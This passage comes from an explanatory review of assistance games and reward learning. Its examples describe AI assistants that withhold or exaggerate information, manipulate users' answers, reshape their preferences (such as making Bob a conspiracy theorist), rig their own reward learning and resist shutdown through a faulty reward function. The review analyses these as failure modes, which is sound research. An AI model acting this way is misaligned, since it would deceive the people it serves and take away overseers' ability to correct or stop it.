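The manual makes her err slightly less often when a lot is at stake and much more often when little is. She already makes few mistakes at a difference of 4, so raising it to 7 prevents very few, but lowering it to 1 makes her err more than a quarter of the time.

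One might expect the summary to be most useful to people who make the most mistakes. In this example it is the other way round:

| β | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The summary is better only when β is above about 0.774. An error-prone person gains more from the manual, because it makes her pay attention when the difference is 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that for small enough β, extra information never lowers the expected reward in a single decision. Their proof for large β covers information that shows only how much better the best option is, and finds that withholding it helps. (The proposition as printed has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof and the example agree.)

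With these values, the summary never beats the manual by more than 0.09 points, whatever β is, but it can fall short by as much as 0.34. An assistant unsure of how careful she is would therefore risk more by hiding the values than by showing them. Other games can have different stakes. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so Emmons and colleagues can rescale the example to produce, for any β, a game in which the best assistant withholds information.

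### Five products

To see how these pressures combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some of them and can communicate only by hiding products. It hides a fixed number, from zero to four, and the human chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she can see.

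For a given number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest second quality, counting any it hasn't seen as 0.5. This passes on some of what it knows, but may also remove the product that she would have liked best. Emmons and colleagues estimated the average reward from 30,000 simulated games for each setting. If she always picks the best product she can see, the averages also follow directly from the rules:

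| Products hidden | Assistant has seen none | Assistant has seen two | Assistant has seen all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no private information should hide nothing, as the theorem predicts. An assistant that has seen two products should hide one, and an assistant that has seen all five should hide two or three. Even then, hiding products is a poor substitute for telling her what the assistant knows. If it could tell her everything and she added up the qualities herself, the average would be 1.48.

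The benefit of hiding products depends heavily on how rational the human is. Emmons and colleagues varied her rationality, β, from 0.01 to 100 for an assistant that has seen two products. At β = 0.01 she chooses almost at random and earns about 1.00 on average if she sees everything. The assistant should then hide four products, which raises her average to 1.21 but leaves her nothing to decide. If the assistant treats a perfect chooser as random, she also gets 1.21, although she would have earned 1.33 from the full display.

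No people took part in the experiment, and the rule for hiding products is crude. The assistant has to hide the same number whether it has seen two excellent products or two terrible ones. The simulation shows how the trade-off works in one game, but it does not estimate how much a real shopper would gain or lose.

### Interference or deception?

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because, in their analysis, the human doesn't necessarily end up with false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can treat the assistant as part of the environment and use Bayes' rule to work out what each observation means. Her beliefs are then *calibrated*, so things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain than she could have been, but her beliefs stay calibrated. The same holds if the assistant changes its policy between games by a rule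 she knows, or if she has only a calibrated prior over the policies it might be using.

These conditions are much harder to meet outside the model. People who use a large neural network don't know its policy, and they are unlikely to have a calibrated prior over its possible policies. Without such knowledge, a woman who sees the shortened CUDA list will wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. Her false belief leads her to a version that works, so it does no harm if the game ends there. In a longer task, however, she might tell a colleague that the version he uses has been withdrawn.

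There is some tension in Emmons and colleagues' argument. They find the shortened list plausible because a human can take it at face value, but a human who does so will end up with false beliefs. The fake choice between machines is worse in this respect, because a user who doesn't know that the assistant relabels machines will believe she has been offered a GPU machine. Most people would call that deception, whatever the motive.

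When the human doesn't know the assistant's policy, the assistant also has a reason to exaggerate, not only to leave things out. Suppose it could write a page that always gives the better flag's value as 7. If she believes the page, she chooses correctly 99.91% of the time and earns almost 4.00 on average, more than with either honest page. Once she knows that the assistant always writes 7, the number gives her no information, and the page is only as useful as the short summary.

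Economists have found a similar problem in models of advice. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) studies an adviser whose audience must make an effort to pay attention. Even if the two want the same thing, committing to a policy in advance is valuable because the adviser will otherwise exaggerate. This is an argument for publishing a rule for what an assistant filters and checking that the assistant follows it. Users could then correct for the filtering, and the designer could forbid all false statements, even those that would raise the reward in a particular case.

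### Do people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes?

Emmons and colleagues describe the manual in the flags example as long and easy to misread, but their calculation doesn't depend on its length. A single line giving both values would produce the same 3.86, because a Boltzmann-rational human's mistakes depend only on the difference in value. At β = 1, someone who has just read that flag 1 is worth 1 and flag 2 is worth 0 still has a 27% chance of picking flag 2, which is hard to believe if she wants the better flag.

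The result also depends on how her error rate is assumed to vary with the stakes. If she instead pressed the wrong key 5% of the time whatever the stakes, she would earn 3.80 with either page, and the assistant would have no reason to hide anything.

Yet the Boltzmann formula can be more than an arbitrary way to add noise. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive a generalised version of it by modelling a person who decides how much effort to put into studying her options. If the options look equally good beforehand, as the two flags do, the result is the ordinary formula, according to an earlier paper of the same title (McKay and Matejka, 2011). Her mistakes are then sensible, since it isn't worth studying hard to gain one point.

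This way of looking at it changes which page is better for her. When attention costs 1 point per unit of information used, the model produces the same choice probabilities as β = 1. Applied to the two pages, it gives the following averages:

| | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the flag she chooses | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Cost of her attention | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Net benefit | 3.46 | 3.33 |

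The summary leads to better choices only because it makes her work harder. She can't tell when the stakes are low, so she takes the same care every time. With the manual, she can save her effort for when the stakes are high, and she is better off overall. In this model the manual can never be worse for her, since she could always ignore whatever isn't in the summary.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, identify when an adviser would still prefer to withhold information. Their adviser wants the reader to decide well but ignores her effort. Full information is then guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. If there are several, the adviser may do better to hide one so that she attends to another. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) explains that with only two possible states, the reader can't misuse information because she can only use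 it to tell one state from the other. The flags involve two issues, which flag is better and by how much, and hiding the second makes her concentrate on the first.

A careful model of attention can also produce the third incentive, so it isn't purely an artefact of the Boltzmann formula. But the model produces it when the assistant's reward leaves out the human's effort, which in an assistance game is a mistake in the reward function. The exact numbers also depend on how the model measures the effort of attention. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that measuring this effort by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, leads to the Boltzmann form, and that other measures lead to other choice rules.

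These models ignore the fact that a reader has to search a real manual for the line she needs. Saving her that work is probably the best reason for an assistant to offer a summary, but it doesn't justify keeping the manual from her. The assistant can put the summary first and link to the manual, which lets her decide how much more to read.

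## When does an assistant gain by changing what the human says or wants?

An assistant that hides information changes what the human sees, but it may also be able to change what she says, does or wants. Changing her answers alters only the assistant's evidence about θ. Changing her behaviour also alters what happens in the kitchen. Changing her preferences alters θ itself, which an assistance game treats as fixed.

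### A question with only one answer

A constructed example shows when a robot gains by changing a human's answer. The robot can do task A or task B, and thinks she is equally likely to want either. A is worth 10 if she wants it, B is worth 4 if she wants it, and the wrong task is worth 0. Asking her does not reduce these values. If the robot asks an honest question and follows her reply, it gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 on average. It can also nudge her, perhaps with a leading question, so that she says "A" whatever she wants.

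A robot that understands the nudge knows that a nudged reply would carry no information about what she wants. It would have to guess, and its best guess, A, would earn ½ × 10 = 5 on average, so it asks without nudging. A second robot correctly predicts that she will say "A" after a nudge, but still reads the reply as honest teaching. It expects to become certain that she wants A and to earn 10, so it nudges her and earns 5 on average. A third robot doesn't know that nudges work. It would also misread her reply, but it expects 7 with or without the nudge, so it has no reason to use one.

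| Robot | Predicted reply after a nudge | What it infers from "A" | Expected value of nudging | Actual value of nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the nudge | "A" | nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Predicts the effect but trusts the reply | "A" | she wants A | 10 | 5 |
| Doesn't know nudges work | an honest reply | she wants A | 7 | 5 |

The robot that nudges her goes wrong because it uses one model to predict her and another to interpret her. A consistent Bayesian uses the same model for both, and so cannot expect to move its own belief in a chosen direction. Let b(θ) be its belief before it acts, and let x be whatever it does to get a reply. It expects the reply a with probability

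P(a | x) = Σ_θ b(θ) × P(a | θ, x).

After hearing a, its belief in θ becomes b(θ) × P(a | θ, x) / P(a | x). To find the belief it expects to end up with, weight each possible new belief by the probability of the reply that leads to it:

Σₐ P(a | x) × b(θ) × P(a | θ, x) / P(a | x) = b(θ) × Σₐ P(a | θ, x) = b(θ).

The expected new belief equals the old one, whatever x is. An honest question moves the robot's belief in A to 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages ½, and the nudge leaves it at ½. Only the inconsistent robot expects its belief to rise from ½ to 1 every time.

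Weaker nudges don't help a consistent robot either. If the nudge works on half of the people who want B, the human says "A" three times in four, and hearing "A" raises the robot's belief in A to two thirds. The robot then earns 6 on average, still less than 7.

But a consistent robot can gain by changing what she says if the change makes her replies more accurate. Suppose she only vaguely understands what the tasks involve and names the wrong one 20% of the time. Following her reply is then worth 5.6. If a short explanation removes her errors, the value rises to 7, so the robot has a reason to explain.

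The derivation requires that the robot use the same model to predict the human's behavior and to interpret it, and that θ not depend on what the robot does.

### Would a CIRL robot manipulate her answers?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that a robot would gain by manipulating the human, because CIRL specifies very little about how people make mistakes. If the robot assumes that the human is perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate her, it can make her confirm that she has whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. In his example, someone at gunpoint says that she is perfectly happy, and a robot that assumes she is rational concludes that she enjoys being threatened. Armstrong thought that a richer model of human error would not solve the problem, because the robot would steer the learning of that model too.

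Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaves this way. A robot that doesn't recognise its effect on her words has no reason to produce that effect, and one that does recognise it won't take the words as evidence. He allowed two exceptions, matching the two conditions above. The designer might dictate how the robot updates instead of giving it a model of her, or might give it a model in which its actions change her preferences. He didn't think anyone would do either.

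Jessica Taylor tried to specify the robot that Armstrong feared, and ended up with one that uses separate models to predict the human and to infer her goal, as in the nudging example. Taylor said that this design didn't match the CIRL literature and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended it. In her own example, a robot with a single model thinks there is a 40% chance that the human likes heroin. Having heroin is worth 5 to the human if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, and she reports her taste correctly 80% of the time. Giving her the drug is worth −1 on average, and the robot expects to learn just as much from her report without it, so it doesn't give her any.

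Armstrong denied that his robot needed two conflicting models. It could explain everything with one odd hypothesis: the human likes heroin if a certain minor event occurs, and that event occurs only when the robot forces heroin on her. This robot can be a consistent Bayesian. It doesn't expect to shift its belief about θ, because it already believes, wrongly, that forcing the drug on her gives her what she wants. Its model is misspecified, and updating correctly doesn't prevent that.

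Christiano's reply holds for a robot that solves the assistance game with a sound model of the human, but it is less reassuring about systems that only approximate this. Training by trial and error can teach a system which actions lead to favourable answers, while under a fixed scoring rule every answer is scored as if it were accurate. Such a system would behave like the inconsistent robot even though nobody designed it to, which is one reason to test language models for manipulation.

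### Changing what she does

Even a consistent robot may gain by changing the human's behaviour, because her actions affect the reward as well as the robot's evidence. Suppose that in the nudging example she chooses the task herself and picks the wrong one with probability e. Letting her choose is worth 7(1 − e), while steering her to A is worth 5, so the robot should steer her if e is above 2/7, or about 29%. If its estimate of e is right, people do better on average, although everyone who wanted B gets A.

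Manipulation also destroys information. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* shows that if an agent can manipulate a person's behaviour arbitrarily, it can learn nothing about her reward by watching her. Making her unmanipulated actions more valuable as evidence therefore reduces the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

Armstrong restated his objection more formally in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. In this version, the robot's first move gives no reward and doesn't affect the state. But one possible move tricks the human, drugs her or exposes her to effective propaganda. If the robot makes that move, she acts from then on as though her reward parameter were θ′; otherwise she acts on her true θ.

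The robot could interpret the manipulated behaviour as irrational, but it would need further assumptions, because behaviour alone doesn't identify a reward function. If it could already recognise its own manipulative moves, the problem would not arise. It could instead assume the human is rational throughout, but then generally no single θ fits her behaviour, because a CIRL reward depends only on the current state and actions. In practice, the robot would be choosing her goal with its first move, and would have a reason to pick whichever goal is easier to satisfy.

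If rewards can depend on the whole history, the robot can also conclude that she has always wanted tea if left alone and coffee if manipulated. It is then learning a fixed fact, but it still decides which drink she gets, and it can't learn from her behaviour how much each is worth to her. If tea is worth 4, coffee after manipulation could be worth 10 or 1, and she would act the same way in both cases. Whether the robot manipulates her therefore depends on the probability its prior assigns to each value.

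A commenter objected that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the state, but the robot doesn't know θ, so the state can't contain everything in the human's head. To represent manipulation, the model would need a hidden mental state and a transition function that lets the robot's actions change it.

The objection is largely right about the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it. The human's policy may respond to anything the robot has done, but nothing can change θ, and in an optimal policy pair she never works towards a different goal. This weakens Armstrong's case against CIRL as a mathematical model. It also means that the theorems about optimal pairs give no guarantees about people whom a robot can trick or drug.

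### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong's later work applies to any system that acts while it is still learning its reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a *learning process* as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the right reward function and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

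P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the history and μ is a possible environment.

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the right career, and a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is. This rule of asking one parent and accepting the answer can have different properties, depending on what the parents would say.

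| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with both careers equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds stay even, but the choice settles the career when they disagree |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

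An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, for the same reason that a consistent Bayesian can't expect to change its own belief. The middle row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, there is no fact about which career is right until the child asks.

Influenceable learning can go badly wrong even if the average stays fixed. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can swap the reward functions for the two colors. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is always rewarded when its opponent wins, which it can easily bring about by playing to lose.

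An agent with a riggable learning process may accept an outcome that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, and asking the mother subtracts 1 from both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice, while any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

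They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 per turn, and the right career was defined as whatever the mother would say. When both parents would say doctor, the agent with riggable learning avoided them. Without asking, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it took the money for a nominal reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent that went straight to the stethoscope. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the agent with riggable learning asked the father because he was closer, and got a nominal reward of 5.2 but a true reward of 2.45.

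As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. An instruction to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now is riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing the note. But the agent then has to work out what would have happened, and the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A designer may therefore have to choose between protecting the process from the agent and leaving it open to later correction.

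In these terms, the robot that trusts a nudged reply has a riggable learning process, because nudging raises the probability it expects to assign to A from one half to 1. CIRL with a correct model of the human is uninfluenceable, because θ is drawn at random before anyone acts.

### When there is no fixed goal to learn

People's goals change, often without an assistant's influence. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests assistants that must follow a partner whose hidden goal changes during play, and finds that a standard multi-agent learning method fails. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward function of someone who is still learning how to act, whereas earlier work on imperfect humans assumed a fixed policy. The problem is harder when the assistant can cause the change.

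Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier.

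To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic reward MDP* (DR-MDP), in which θ can change along with the state. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ. θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. In their analysis, the assistant knows every reward function and how each action changes θ, so uncertainty causes none of the difficulties.

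In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values each exposure at −100. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at +100. If the assistant then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so a designer has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that decision.

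| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The assistant makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Anything is allowed if it wins her over by then |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Her old preferences stay in force after she has changed her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have been at each step without the assistant | Improvements caused by the assistant don't count, and harmful influence is still possible |
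| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the assistant | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | The assistant is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the assistant may still push her away from it |
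| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Real-time reward scores each moment by Bob's view at that moment. Over ten steps, constant exposure gets a total reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the assistant makes Bob a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Under final reward, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

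Optimizing Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him that way and draw him back if he ever recovers. Retraining on his current preferences may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same.

Maximizing a person's initial reward can also lead an assistant to cause a change that the person will dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he will hate the life and value each step at −10. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward will still make him a poet and keep him one. Natural shifts reward has the same flaw, and so does privileged reward if the designer decides that Derek's early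 ambition is the correct goal.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves the assistant less time to benefit from any influence it has. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and damages the user's trust only later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. A long horizon makes slow influence possible again and gives the assistant more time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which one action changes θ permanently. If the person's average real-time reward is then higher than it could have been without the change, a sufficiently long horizon gives the assistant an incentive to take that action.

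The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*: every reward function the person could come to have must rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, it accepts only those that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. If the assistant could also clear Bob's inbox, and both versions of him would welcome this, ParetoUD would require the assistant to do so. It would still rule out showing him a conspiracy theory, and if the two versions disagreed about the inbox as well, it might leave the assistant with nothing to do.

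Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between being too cautious and making contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are tiny, but each is enough to show that an objective can fail, though not how often it would fail with real users.

### A reply that accepts influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that using technology helps form them. They find ParetoUD so conservative that it would probably often recommend doing nothing.

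One of their reasons for this, that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, is mistaken. Inaction is guaranteed to meet only the first requirement. In the inbox example, it fails the second because another policy is better for both versions of Bob. The practical criticism is still valid, and Carroll and colleagues also make it.

Kanwal and Tran propose that the assistant maximize an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints on how it may change her. One constraint limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as when someone works longer hours to support a family and ends up neglecting them. Another limits how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences.

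The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing. Limits on manipulation and belief change would have to rule out his case. Someone has to set a numerical tolerance for each limit. Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch, so it doesn't remove the judgments that Carroll and colleagues found unavoidable, but it gives designers a place to state them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to populations and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks, differences between people and a changing environment.

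### Telling help from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues say an assistant influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. By this definition, a good teacher, a therapist and a propagandist all influence people. Influence is often the reason for using an assistant, as with tutoring systems and therapy chatbots.

The rewards alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who dreads exercise until a coach gets him started and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues note that a new story can make the influence seem desirable even though the mathematical structure is the same. Distinguishing help from manipulation therefore requires other information, such as how the influence works.

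*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and evidence and leaves the person able to reflect. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason, and deception is the special case that works by causing false beliefs. In the constructed example, explaining the two tasks is teaching, while the leading question is manipulation. If θ is fixed, they can also be distinguished by their effects, whatever the method, because the explanation makes her answers a better guide to what she wants and the leading question makes them a worse one. If θ can change, this comparison no longer works, because her new answers may accurately report a preference that the assistant gave her.

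Researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For example, a supermarket that puts fruit and vegetables at eye level influences shoppers without giving them reasons, but the intention is to improve their diet (*Manipulation and the AI Act*, 2025). Asking people whether they feel manipulated may not resolve the disagreement. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that a system could change users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they accept covert influence as ordinary persuasion.

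Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less faithful to her values. If she cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear, an assistant might convince her that it is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view. Neither a change in behaviour nor reliance on someone else's judgment counts by itself.

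Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for any of these harms, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. Sharma and colleagues measured potential harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand or did afterwards. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. A system trained only on the thumbs-up ratings would get no signal from that later regret.

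## Does uncertainty about the goal keep the robot open to correction?

The errors described so far would do less harm if people could notice them and stop the robot. A *corrigible* system lets people alter it or switch it off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues framed this as a research problem in 2015, and also wanted such a system to repair broken safety measures and not deceive its programmers. Russell worries that a machine with a fixed goal would resist correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a robot unsure of the goal would behave differently.

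### One decision and a switch

Suppose a robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. This is worth 10 if the woman it works for wants them gone and −10 if she wants to keep them. She knows which, but the robot only thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants them gone. It has three options:

- It can act at once, leaving her no chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The average reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
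- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is again worth 0.

If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the robot never throws out papers she wants. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

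This is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that she wants the papers gone, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10ε, so it defers only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

In both cases, the robot waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess is. This rule holds because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. When one mistake is much worse, even a small chance of making it can be enough to keep the robot waiting. If throwing out papers she wanted lost 500 instead of 10, a robot that was 99% sure would wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

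Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As in other value-of-information arguments, waiting helps because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is worth taking before anything irreversible happens. This benefit requires her decision to depend on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half of the time, waiting in the 60% case would be worth only 1. For the same reason, a robot has no reason to welcome a shutdown that happens whether or not its plans are good, such as one caused by lightning.

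For a human who makes mistakes, they give a formula that assumes the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast this probability rises as the action gets better for her. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions respond to how good the action is for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if her corrections, meaning decisions that override its best guess, were random.

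*The Off-Switch Game* argues that a robot should not always defer. In its example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It describes the normal distribution and the Boltzmann model of error as unrealistic in most cases.

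A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports 99% confidence, but the designer makes the robot act as though it were only 60% confident. If the woman errs 10% of the time, the robot waits for her and earns 8.9 on average, instead of the 9.8 it would earn by acting immediately. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, average reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced it more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

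### Obedience falls as the robot learns

The off-switch game covers a single decision, and the robot's belief about the goal is specified in advance. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its belief from a person's orders over many rounds. In each round, the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to obey.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences, θ, from all her orders so far and does what seems best for her. If the second robot has a correct model and plans optimally, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. But it can only do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns θ, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones for her. Less rational people eventually gain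 more from having this robot instead of the obedient one, though it takes longer to learn from their orders.

This case for disobedience assumes that the true θ is among the robot's candidates. Suppose a machine makes small weak coffees, medium ones and large strong ones, and the robot thinks the human's reward is a weighted sum of size and strength. Whatever the weights, either the small or the large coffee is at least as good as the medium. If she orders a medium because a large one won't fit her cup, the robot will treat the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

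In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied how many features the robot's model of the reward included. A robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could earn less reward than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still earned more reward than one that always obeyed. They conclude that a designer who is unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

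They also found an advantage in a cruder way of learning, maximum likelihood, in which the robot ignores its prior and adopts whichever θ makes her orders most likely. Unlike the optimal robot, this robot obeys her first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one, and it behaves the same if the designer has misjudged β. Doubling the assumed β halves the estimated weights, which does not change how the robot ranks the options.

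The first property provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which was ten rounds in the simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with a good model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

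### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out an error that the test would miss. Suppose a robot's software records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but once it acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

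Carey's main scenario involves a mistake in the reward function. A robot must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human's θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has mistakenly written the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

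The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which reduces the average reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. The human would therefore be better off without the robot, no matter how well she advises it.

Carey then lets her tell the robot to shut down before the risky action does its damage. This doesn't help if the robot is free to decide whether to comply, because under its faulty reward function carrying on is better for either θ. It treats her instruction as one of the rare mistakes it expects her to make. Carey tries several repairs:

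| Repair | What the faulty robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to a shutdown instruction | Shuts down when told to | Average reward of 0.9 if she recommends the safe action and stops any robot that ignores her |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the point where she could stop it | Takes the detour | The average is negative again |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | The average is 0, because a robot without the error shuts down too |
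| Reward shutdown with whatever the robot would have expected from carrying on | Shuts down if the detour carries a small penalty, and takes it if there is a small gain | Depends on trivial details |

The small gain in the last row could come from reusing the shutdown button's parts for something else.

The faulty robot ignores her advice in this scenario because it gives the correct reward function zero probability. Suppose instead that it gave the correct function a probability of 10% and expected her to recommend the wrong action once in 200 times. If she then recommended the safe action, the robot's probability that the risky one is disastrous would rise from 5% to about 91%, and it would take her advice. But a programmer who hasn't noticed a sign error is unlikely to have included the correct version as an alternative.

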